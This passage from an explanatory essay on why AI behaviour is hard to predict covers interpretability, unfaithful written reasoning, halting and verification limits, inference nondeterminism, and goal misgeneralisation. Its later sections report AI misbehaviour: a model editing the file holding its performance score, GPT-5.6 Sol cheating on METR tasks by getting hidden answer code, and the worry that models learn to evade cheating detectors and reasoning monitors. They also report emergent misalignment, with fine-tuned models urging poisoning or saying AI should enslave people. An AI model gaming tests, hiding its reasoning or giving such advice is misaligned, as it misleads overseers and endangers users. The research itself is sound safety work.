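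In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to keep writing in Spanish therefore did not depend on the pattern it used to name the language.

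According to Anthropic, these reportable patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. Most of its practised skills therefore run on processes it cannot readily put into words, so the addition example looks less unusual.

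The boundary can move, however. Models keep track of how many characters they have written on a line because this helps them predict where the line will end. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the count is not normally among the reportable patterns, but it is when the task requires it. People can do something similar when they start to pay attention to a habit.

Anthropic studied its own model and invited the outside commentaries, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs a research team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. In his contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he accepts that models have a store of intermediate results that the lens can partly read. He is not convinced by all the finer claims, and thinks some may have other explanations or may not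 hold for other models. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

### How far can people trust written reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be true than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads it as it writes and can use it to reach the answer. The explanation about carrying the 1 came after the answer, 95, so it could not have helped to produce it.

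Even so, reasoning written before an answer may not show how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 64, and the tracing indicated that the model did calculate the 8 it wrote down. They then gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and mentioned that the user had got a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (It is about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees.) When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model wrote reasoning that led to those instead.

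Both pieces of reasoning read like ordinary calculation. The researchers could tell them apart by looking inside the model, or more simply by changing the hint to see whether the answer changed. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, likewise warns that it remains unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they provide.

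Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding came largely from tests that pushed the model to avoid detection. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra nevertheless broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

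There had been some warning of this. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of a looped transformer, which runs internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything. The experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

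Reading internal patterns could make up for some of this. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, the model instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, the lens returned the word "manipulation". But someone still has to interpret that word. The model could have been representing its own intention, or classifying what the text described, as a reader of a crime novel might.

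### How much can these methods explain?

Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour people can explain. The nearest figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, whose tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they stress that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their second network imitates the original imperfectly, and the tracing does not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. The figure of less than a tenth for reportable patterns measures how much of the internal activity those patterns make up, so it can't be added to the share explained.

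Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work on one small network with one simple task. The strongest doubts come from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, such as weights. According to a report on *AlgZoo*, the largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. They argue in *AlgZoo* that people will probably have to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred such numbers before they can fully understand one with billions.

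This seems to conflict with the success on modular addition, since that network had more than 200,000 weights. The difference is partly that the Alignment Research Center sets a stricter standard for full understanding, and probably partly the task. Addition on a circle has a short mathematical description, so one formula can account for thousands of weights. The hospital's patients may have no such description. A network that forecasts their condition may rely on a vast number of small regularities, like the "ten thousand special cases" that defeated the builders of expert systems. A complete account of its method might then be nearly as long as its list of weights.

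Partial explanations can still be useful. A hospital could discover that its network treats asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, and correct that fault, without understanding most of the network. Showing that the network has no other fault of this kind is much harder, because one could be in the part that nobody has explained.

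## Does following a procedure make a machine predictable?

Someone can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a remark people still quote to argue that a machine cannot surprise its makers. The same note sets out steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each new member takes more work than the last. Somebody who ordered the hundredth would know exactly what the machine had to do but would still have to wait for the answer.

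### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing thought Lovelace had judged fairly on the evidence she had. But he thought a later version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, was plainly false. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and got it wrong. He traced the objection to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

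Turing's reply that machines surprised him is weak by itself, since a more careful man would have been surprised less often. His small program on the Manchester computer is a stronger example. He defied anyone who could see only its replies to predict the next one. Trying all of the roughly 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers as inputs, at two seconds each, would take about 600 million years. Turing had the program, so he could have worked out any reply with pencil and paper, although he would then have been carrying out the procedure himself.

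Turing's best reply to Lovelace concerns machines that learn. In ordinary computing, he wrote, people aim to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, but achieve this only "with a struggle". The teacher of a learning machine would know little about what was going on inside it, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thought this made Lovelace's remark look strange. Abramson (2008), in *Turing’s Responses to Two Objections*, also treats learning machines as central to Turing's answer.

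Turing noted that a learning machine might seem impossible, because learning changes a machine's rules, and those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the less basic rules, and drew a parallel with the United States Constitution. Similarly, when a modern neural network is trained, the training program stays the same while the weights change. An engineer can therefore know the permanent rules completely without knowing what the machine will learn.

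### Is surprise the same as originality?

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing changed the subject, because Lovelace wrote about originating something and never mentioned surprise. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend can prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. Delacroix thinks many surprises are trivial because they show only that the observer could not store or process enough information. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating it. Delacroix points out that a mother often can't anticipate what her toddler will do next, but nobody calls the toddler original for that reason.

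She accepts that some surprises matter more. AlphaGo's move 37 made experts rethink how to play Go, but she credits the experts with originating the new understanding, because they recognised what the move called into question. AlphaGo had only found a strong move within the rules. She thinks that originating something requires understanding people's shared expectations and trying to change them while remaining intelligible to those people.

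Delacroix is right that surprise does not prove originality. Her claim that originality requires an effort to change expectations is harder to settle, because it raises the same dispute as Brian Cantwell Smith's requirement that a machine must care. But her objection does not show that makers can foresee what their machines will do. A surprise that comes from the observer's limits is still a surprise, and every designer has such limits, so it does not help a hospital that someone with unlimited time could have predicted its system's mistake.

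### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program looked several moves ahead and chose the line that led to the best position it could force. In one version, it scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had, and adjusted the weights as it played.

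In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used programs that learned to play games to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that person might not have foreseen. He thought this meant their maker no longer had complete control over them.

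Samuel disagreed with Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his reply that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". About twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel was still writing of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program had done. Samuel had put in the rules of checkers, the list of features and the method for adjusting the weights, and the program's moves followed from these and from the games it had played. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has, in the same sense, put in every theorem, including those nobody will prove for another century. So Samuel was right that the program worked without magic, but this did not make its moves predictable. Wiener made too much of a lost game, since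 Samuel could have switched the machine off at any point.

Wiener's argument about time was better. He conceded that people might in principle understand everything a machine did, but argued that they might not do so until long after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An explanation helps a machine's supervisor prevent harm only if it arrives in time for them to intervene.

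### How a small error grows

Turing believed that digital machines were easier to predict than the rest of nature. He wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A switch in a digital machine is either on or off, so a slight disturbance normally doesn't change it. Turing was right about the hardware, but a program can calculate a formula in which tiny differences grow. In the one-line formula, for example, changing the last digit of the constant completely changed the hundredth number.

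A simpler version takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The first few results from 0.301 are similar, but at the tenth step the two sequences are at about 0.04 and 0.62.

Some trigonometry explains this. Any number between 0 and 1 is the square of the sine of some angle, and the formula turns it into the square of the sine of twice that angle:

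4 × sin²(angle) × cos²(angle) = sin²(2 × angle)

Each step therefore doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. The error in x sometimes shrinks for a step or two, but on average it doubles as well. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰. After 33 steps, the error has doubled 33 times:

10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86

The numbers only run from 0 to 1, so by then the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

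With this formula, someone who knows the starting angle can find the thousandth number directly by multiplying the angle by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but they would need to know the angle to about 300 decimal places. So a person can know a procedure completely and have a quick way to calculate its results, yet be unable to forecast them without knowing the starting point precisely.

This refutes the general claim that anything that follows a procedure is predictable, but it does not show that any particular network is unpredictable. A well-trained network's forecast for a patient should hardly change if his pulse is 81 instead of 80. A language model writing a long answer is more sensitive to small changes, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so changing one early word may change everything after it.

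### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some questions about programs have no general method of answer, however much anyone knows about the starting point. Turing proved the best-known result of this kind in 1936. In its usual modern form, the question is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program, Checker, which receives the text of any program and an input for it, and always reports correctly whether that program will stop.
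2. A second programmer uses it to write Contrary. This program receives the text of a program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Checker reports that it would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.
3. The second programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Checker reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever, and if Checker reports that it will run for ever, it stops.
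4. Checker is wrong either way, so nobody can write a program that does what step 1 supposes.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes and not on how its text is written. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

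To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever sound an alert. Given any program, an engineer could write a new one that runs the original with its alerts suppressed and then sounds an alert. The new program would sound the alert if and only if the original stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

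*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program would harm people. This is correct, but the theorems only rule out a single checker that works for every possible program. They do not stop engineers from refusing to run programs they cannot check, or from proving that a particular program is safe. It is easy to prove, for example, that long division always stops.

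A single pass through a trained network also always stops, because it takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, known in advance. A chatbot's answer ends too if its developers limit the number of tokens. The theorems are more relevant to an agent that can write and run programs without any limit on time or memory, but limiting the agent's steps and the programs' running time would remove that difficulty.

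### Too many inputs to try

If a network always finishes and can receive only a finite number of inputs, somebody could in principle run it on all of them and list the results. The obstacle is how many there are. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens can receive this many different prompts of exactly 100 tokens:

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

A computer that had been trying a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each place, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts.

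Turing described a wheel that clicks round through three positions as an example of a machine that is easy to predict, because its behaviour fits in a small table. The same kind of table for the Manchester computer, which he worked on, would have needed about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, one for each state the computer could be in.

Developers therefore test a sample of prompts. A good sample lets them predict a model's behavior in aggregate, but it does not guarantee how the model will respond to any untested prompt, and an attacker can look for such prompts.

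### Proving what a network will do

People can sometimes prove what a procedure will do without trying every case. They can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, for example, though nobody has added every pair. Researchers in network verification look for similar proofs about trained networks, such as a proof that a network will never give a low risk score to a patient with a very low oxygen level.

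Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that such proofs are possible but can be extremely hard to find. They studied 45 small networks for an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 units of a common kind, which pass on a positive sum but replace a negative one with zero. Once it is fixed which units do which, the network becomes a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Their program saved work by checking a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved some of the properties they wanted, such as that a network would give the right advice in certain positions, and found inputs that violated others.

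Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Given an input that makes a network break a rule, a person can quickly confirm the violation. But nobody knows a method that finds such inputs quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the proof, they built networks whose units acted as "and", "or" and "not". A fast method for checking all networks would therefore also solve logical puzzles for which nobody has found a fast method. As with the halting problem, this result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

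Later tools save time by calculating ranges. Suppose one unit doubles a pulse score and subtracts an oxygen score. If the pulse score is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the oxygen score is between 0.3 and 0.5, the result must be between 0.7 and 1.3. That single calculation covers every patient within those limits, and the tool passes the range on to the next layer. The ranges soon become too wide, because at each unit the tool allows for the worst value of every number, even where those values cannot occur together. The tool then has to split the inputs into smaller groups and repeat the calculation, which takes longer. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has won several of the field's yearly competitions, can handle some networks with millions of weights. They mostly prove modest claims, such as that no slight change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it.

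Verifiers cannot come close to proving anything so general about a language model with billions of weights. Faster computers would solve only part of the problem, because a verifier also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write one for aircraft positions and oxygen levels, but nobody can write one for "gives sensible advice to a worried patient", for the same reasons that nobody could write down the nurse's judgement.

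### Why the same question can get different answers

Developers can remove the randomness from a chatbot's choice of tokens by setting its "temperature" to zero, so that the program always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

In September 2025 researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

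The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A company's servers process many users' prompts together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab describes the server as deterministic because the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But a single user cannot see or control the other requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) therefore asks whether "same input" should include the state of the whole system, and adopts the user's point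 of view.

These rounding differences usually don't change which token a model prefers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two tokens had almost the same score. Nothing changed when the model processed the text alone twice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

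Rare changes add up over a long answer. If each token independently had the same risk of changing as in that small model, a 300-token answer would have about a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one changed token. Batching does not always change the answer, though. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that produced a different answer in a batch of eight, starting at token 58, but the original answer in batches of 32 and 128.

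Engineers can remove this variation, but the software then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same kind of fix to a widely used program for running models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to score their first choice further above the alternatives. The share of answers that changed fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but the models also became slightly less accurate.

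Chatbots often give different outputs for the same prompt, but this is a weak argument for calling machines unpredictable, since engineers know the cause and can fix it. Fixing it would not make the model's answers any easier to foresee. The researchers who got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman knew what the model would write only because they had already run it. Repeatability is more useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to reproduce the mistake.

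### Software that people design to be predictable

People have good reason to believe that most machines they have used are predictable. Turing thought many opinions about what machines can never do came from this kind of experience. A person sees thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like them.

A payroll program is a typical case. The company first decides how to calculate pay, and a programmer then writes instructions to match. An employee who knows her hours, her rate and the tax rules can predict her pay without running the program or reading its code. If the program calculates a different amount, she and the company will agree that it contains a mistake. Programmers also divide such software into small parts, each with a stated purpose, so they can test each one separately. Ordinary programs still surprise their makers, but a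 programmer can usually find the faulty instruction and change it.

With enough effort, engineers can prove that a program matches its description. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Rice's theorem did not rule out such a proof, because the team needed to verify only one program and had designed it with the proof in mind.

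These programs are predictable because people decided what they should do and wrote them in a way that others could follow. Being a procedure is not enough to make a program predictable, since Turing's Manchester program was also a procedure but was not predictable. Engineers who train a network also decide what it should do, but the training determines how it does it, and they may not be able to follow the method afterwards.

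Ordinary software around a network can still limit what it can do. The hospital's forecasting network produces a single number, and a few lines of code turn that number into an alert or no alert. The hospital can be sure that this system will not alter a prescription, even if nobody can predict which patients it will get wrong. An agent with access to the hospital's computers can do much more, so the hospital can be equally sure about the agent only if it has blocked every way the agent could change a prescription.

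## Why do trained systems do things their designers did not foresee?

Training adjusts a system according to its behaviour on particular examples, but many different rules can produce the same behaviour on all of those examples, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For example, the rule 2n gives 2, 4 and 6 as the first three numbers in a series. So does the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), because the extra part is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3. But the fourth number is 8 under the first rule and 14 under the second. Multiplying the extra part by any other number gives another rule that fits the first three numbers, so there are infinitely many such rules.

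A trained network also learns some rule, and which one it learns depends partly on what its layout and training program make easy to learn. Its designers may find out which rule it has learned only when it processes a case where the possible rules give different answers. If Hubert Dreyfus's story about the tank detector is true, the army found out when it took new photographs in different weather.

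### A coin at the right-hand end

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a program to play a video game. The program earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin is at the far right of every training level. The program might learn either to get the coin or to go right.

| Level | Points for "get the coin" | Points for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
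| Test: coin on a ledge off the main path | 10 | 0 |

In training, both rules lead to the same moves and earn the same points, and they would still do so over a million more levels of this kind. But if the engineers moved the coin in two levels out of every hundred, "get the coin" would earn 1,000 points per hundred levels and "go right" as little as 980, so training would favour the first rule.

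Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels so that an agent cannot simply memorise them. The agent learned to dodge enemies and obstacles and reach the coin, which was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, which means pursuing a goal in new situations even though it coincided with the intended goal only during training.

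The researchers also made the wall permeable to check whether the agent was going right or heading for the wall. The agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how many points are still to come, gave its highest values to positions where the agent was touching the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

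Some of their other experiments had less predictable results. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another maze, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including many it could never use. Langosco and colleagues think agents tend to learn substitutes like these because the substitutes are simpler than the real goal or come up more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left most of them caring more about food and love.

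Success rates can hide the fault, because an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

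In this game the fault is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But the engineers have to know that they need to vary the coin's position. A hospital's records contain thousands of similar coincidences, such as which ward uses which brand of monitor, and nobody has a list of them.

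### Scoring well by the wrong means

In CoinRun, the measure of success was right, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels. In specification gaming, a system scores well on the stated measure but fails to do what the designer wanted. For example, a hospital that scored its system by the share of alerts that doctors confirmed might get a system that alerted doctors only to patients who were obviously dying.

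Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose an agent is learning to write programs and earns a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. On hard problems, its honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time. Occasionally it happens to copy the expected answers from a file that somebody left accessible, and these attempts pass 90 per cent of the time. Training makes whatever led to a point more likely, so copying becomes more common relative to honest work. The agent then earns more points by copying, which reinforces copying further.

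OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about ten years earlier, in which an agent trained to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. The agent was harmless, and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong.

Specification gaming can make it hard to measure what stronger systems can do. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The model cheated on some of them, in one case by getting hold of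 hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

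The three calculations differed only in how they scored the same behaviour. A company that counted every pass as a success would conclude that the model could do almost seven weeks of a person's work, while METR's usual rule gives less than a day and a half. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating also left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for that calculation is so wide.

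METR's test alone cannot show that training caused the cheating, and METR adds that the wording of the tasks may affect how often models cheat. OpenAI has better evidence about a different, internal model. When it reviewed a training run for that model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as training went on and that the training had reinforced them.

An obvious remedy is to punish cheating whenever someone detects it. But this runs into the same difficulty as the coin, because "do not cheat" and "do not get caught" earn the same score whenever the detector works, and the second earns more when it fails. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so open. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says that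 it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Training on one narrow task can also change a system's behaviour on subjects that the training never touched. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Jan Betley, a researcher at the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues discovered this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security weakness that the data did not point out. They then asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well it fits human values, at 40.

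That low figure made them suspicious, so they tried questions that had nothing to do with code. When they asked for philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave people. It suggested that a woman fed up with her husband should bake him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on examples with one narrow flaw.

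Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. According to Quanta Magazine, the rate was 5.9 per cent on a larger set of questions. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, gave no misaligned answers unless the researchers asked it for code. Testing the data on the small model first would therefore have given a developer little warning of its effect on the large one.

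Part of the explanation is that the 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and the rule "harm the user when you can". A model trained on a large part of the internet has seen plenty of malicious writing. Fine-tuning may strengthen whatever malicious texts have in common, because doing so also makes insecure code more likely. Researchers at OpenAI similarly proposed in 2025 that models learn many personas from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad medical advice brings out a toxic one.

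A comparison by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class about security. That model did not become misaligned on the usual questions. The difference must have come from the new requests, which made a malicious author less likely.

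Other results count against the persona account, or at least against a simple version of it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content. In this and similar tests, changing the format reduced misalignment by about half on average, although an evil character should presumably be just as evil in either format. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce misalignment. After fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9 per cent). The figure was 4.5 per cent for scatological preferences, and 4.0 per cent for insecure code in an earlier study that the paper cites.

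If these results hold up, it is misleading to say that the models learned to be evil from evil examples. But the effect would be harder to guard against, because a developer could remove every malicious example from the data and still get a misaligned model.

### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Developers have three common remedies for emergent misalignment. They can mix the flawed examples with many good ones, fine-tune the model on good examples afterwards, or add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. The last is called inoculation prompting. It is meant to work because, if the instruction already accounts for the insecure code, training should change the model's general character less.

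Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three remedies can work on the standard questions but leave misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the training data. They tested mixing by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mostly ordinary recipes, but the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, each contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

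They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when they told it to answer the same questions in a format resembling the code, as a piece of text in the programming language Python, the figure rose to 25 per cent. It was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code.

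Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards worked much better. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction to 0.41 per cent, which is still about ten times its rate without the instruction but a small risk for most purposes.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it claim to be Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to questions in a certain format. To test inoculation prompting, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. In most of the resulting models, the claim almost disappeared without the instruction but appeared in nearly 100 per cent of answers with it. The claim also appeared quite often with the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the shared words mattered more than the meaning.

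Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they think the remedies are still worth using. Training models on answers the models had written themselves, which is closer to what companies do, usually reduced the hidden misalignment. But the fishing trip example shows a general problem with testing. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well unless the subject is fish will give the same results on any test that leaves out fish. A tester has to guess which cue triggers the fault, and may have little to go on without having chosen the training data.

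### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, after removing anything unsuitable. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such training can pass on traits that a reader would not find in the text.

Researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't just numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Misalignment spread in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent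 of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A toy example suggests how this can happen. Suppose that a teacher network and a student network each have a single weight, which starts at 0.3 and affects two outputs. Each network's preference for owls is three times its weight, or 0.9, and the number it writes is twice its weight, or 0.6. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises its weight to 0.4, so it writes 0.8. The student is then trained only to write 0.8. It can do this only if its weight also rises to 0.4, which raises its preference for owls from 0.9 to 1.2. But a network with separate weights for owls and numbers could learn to write 0.8 without changing its preference for owls.

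In a real model, each weight affects a vast number of outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any subject cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait and will usually move it closer. This fits their finding that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. That finding also limits the danger, because a developer can avoid the effect by choosing an unrelated teacher. But someone who only reads the training data cannot detect the trait, because neither a person nor an unrelated model can find anything about owls in the numbers.

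### What happened at Hugging Face

The causes described so far can arise in a single isolated system. In July 2026, many agents that could affect one another, and eventually the outside world, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. OpenAI ran the agents on separate virtual computers and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software from a shared internal store. It expected each agent to either solve its task or fail, which would show how dangerous the models were.

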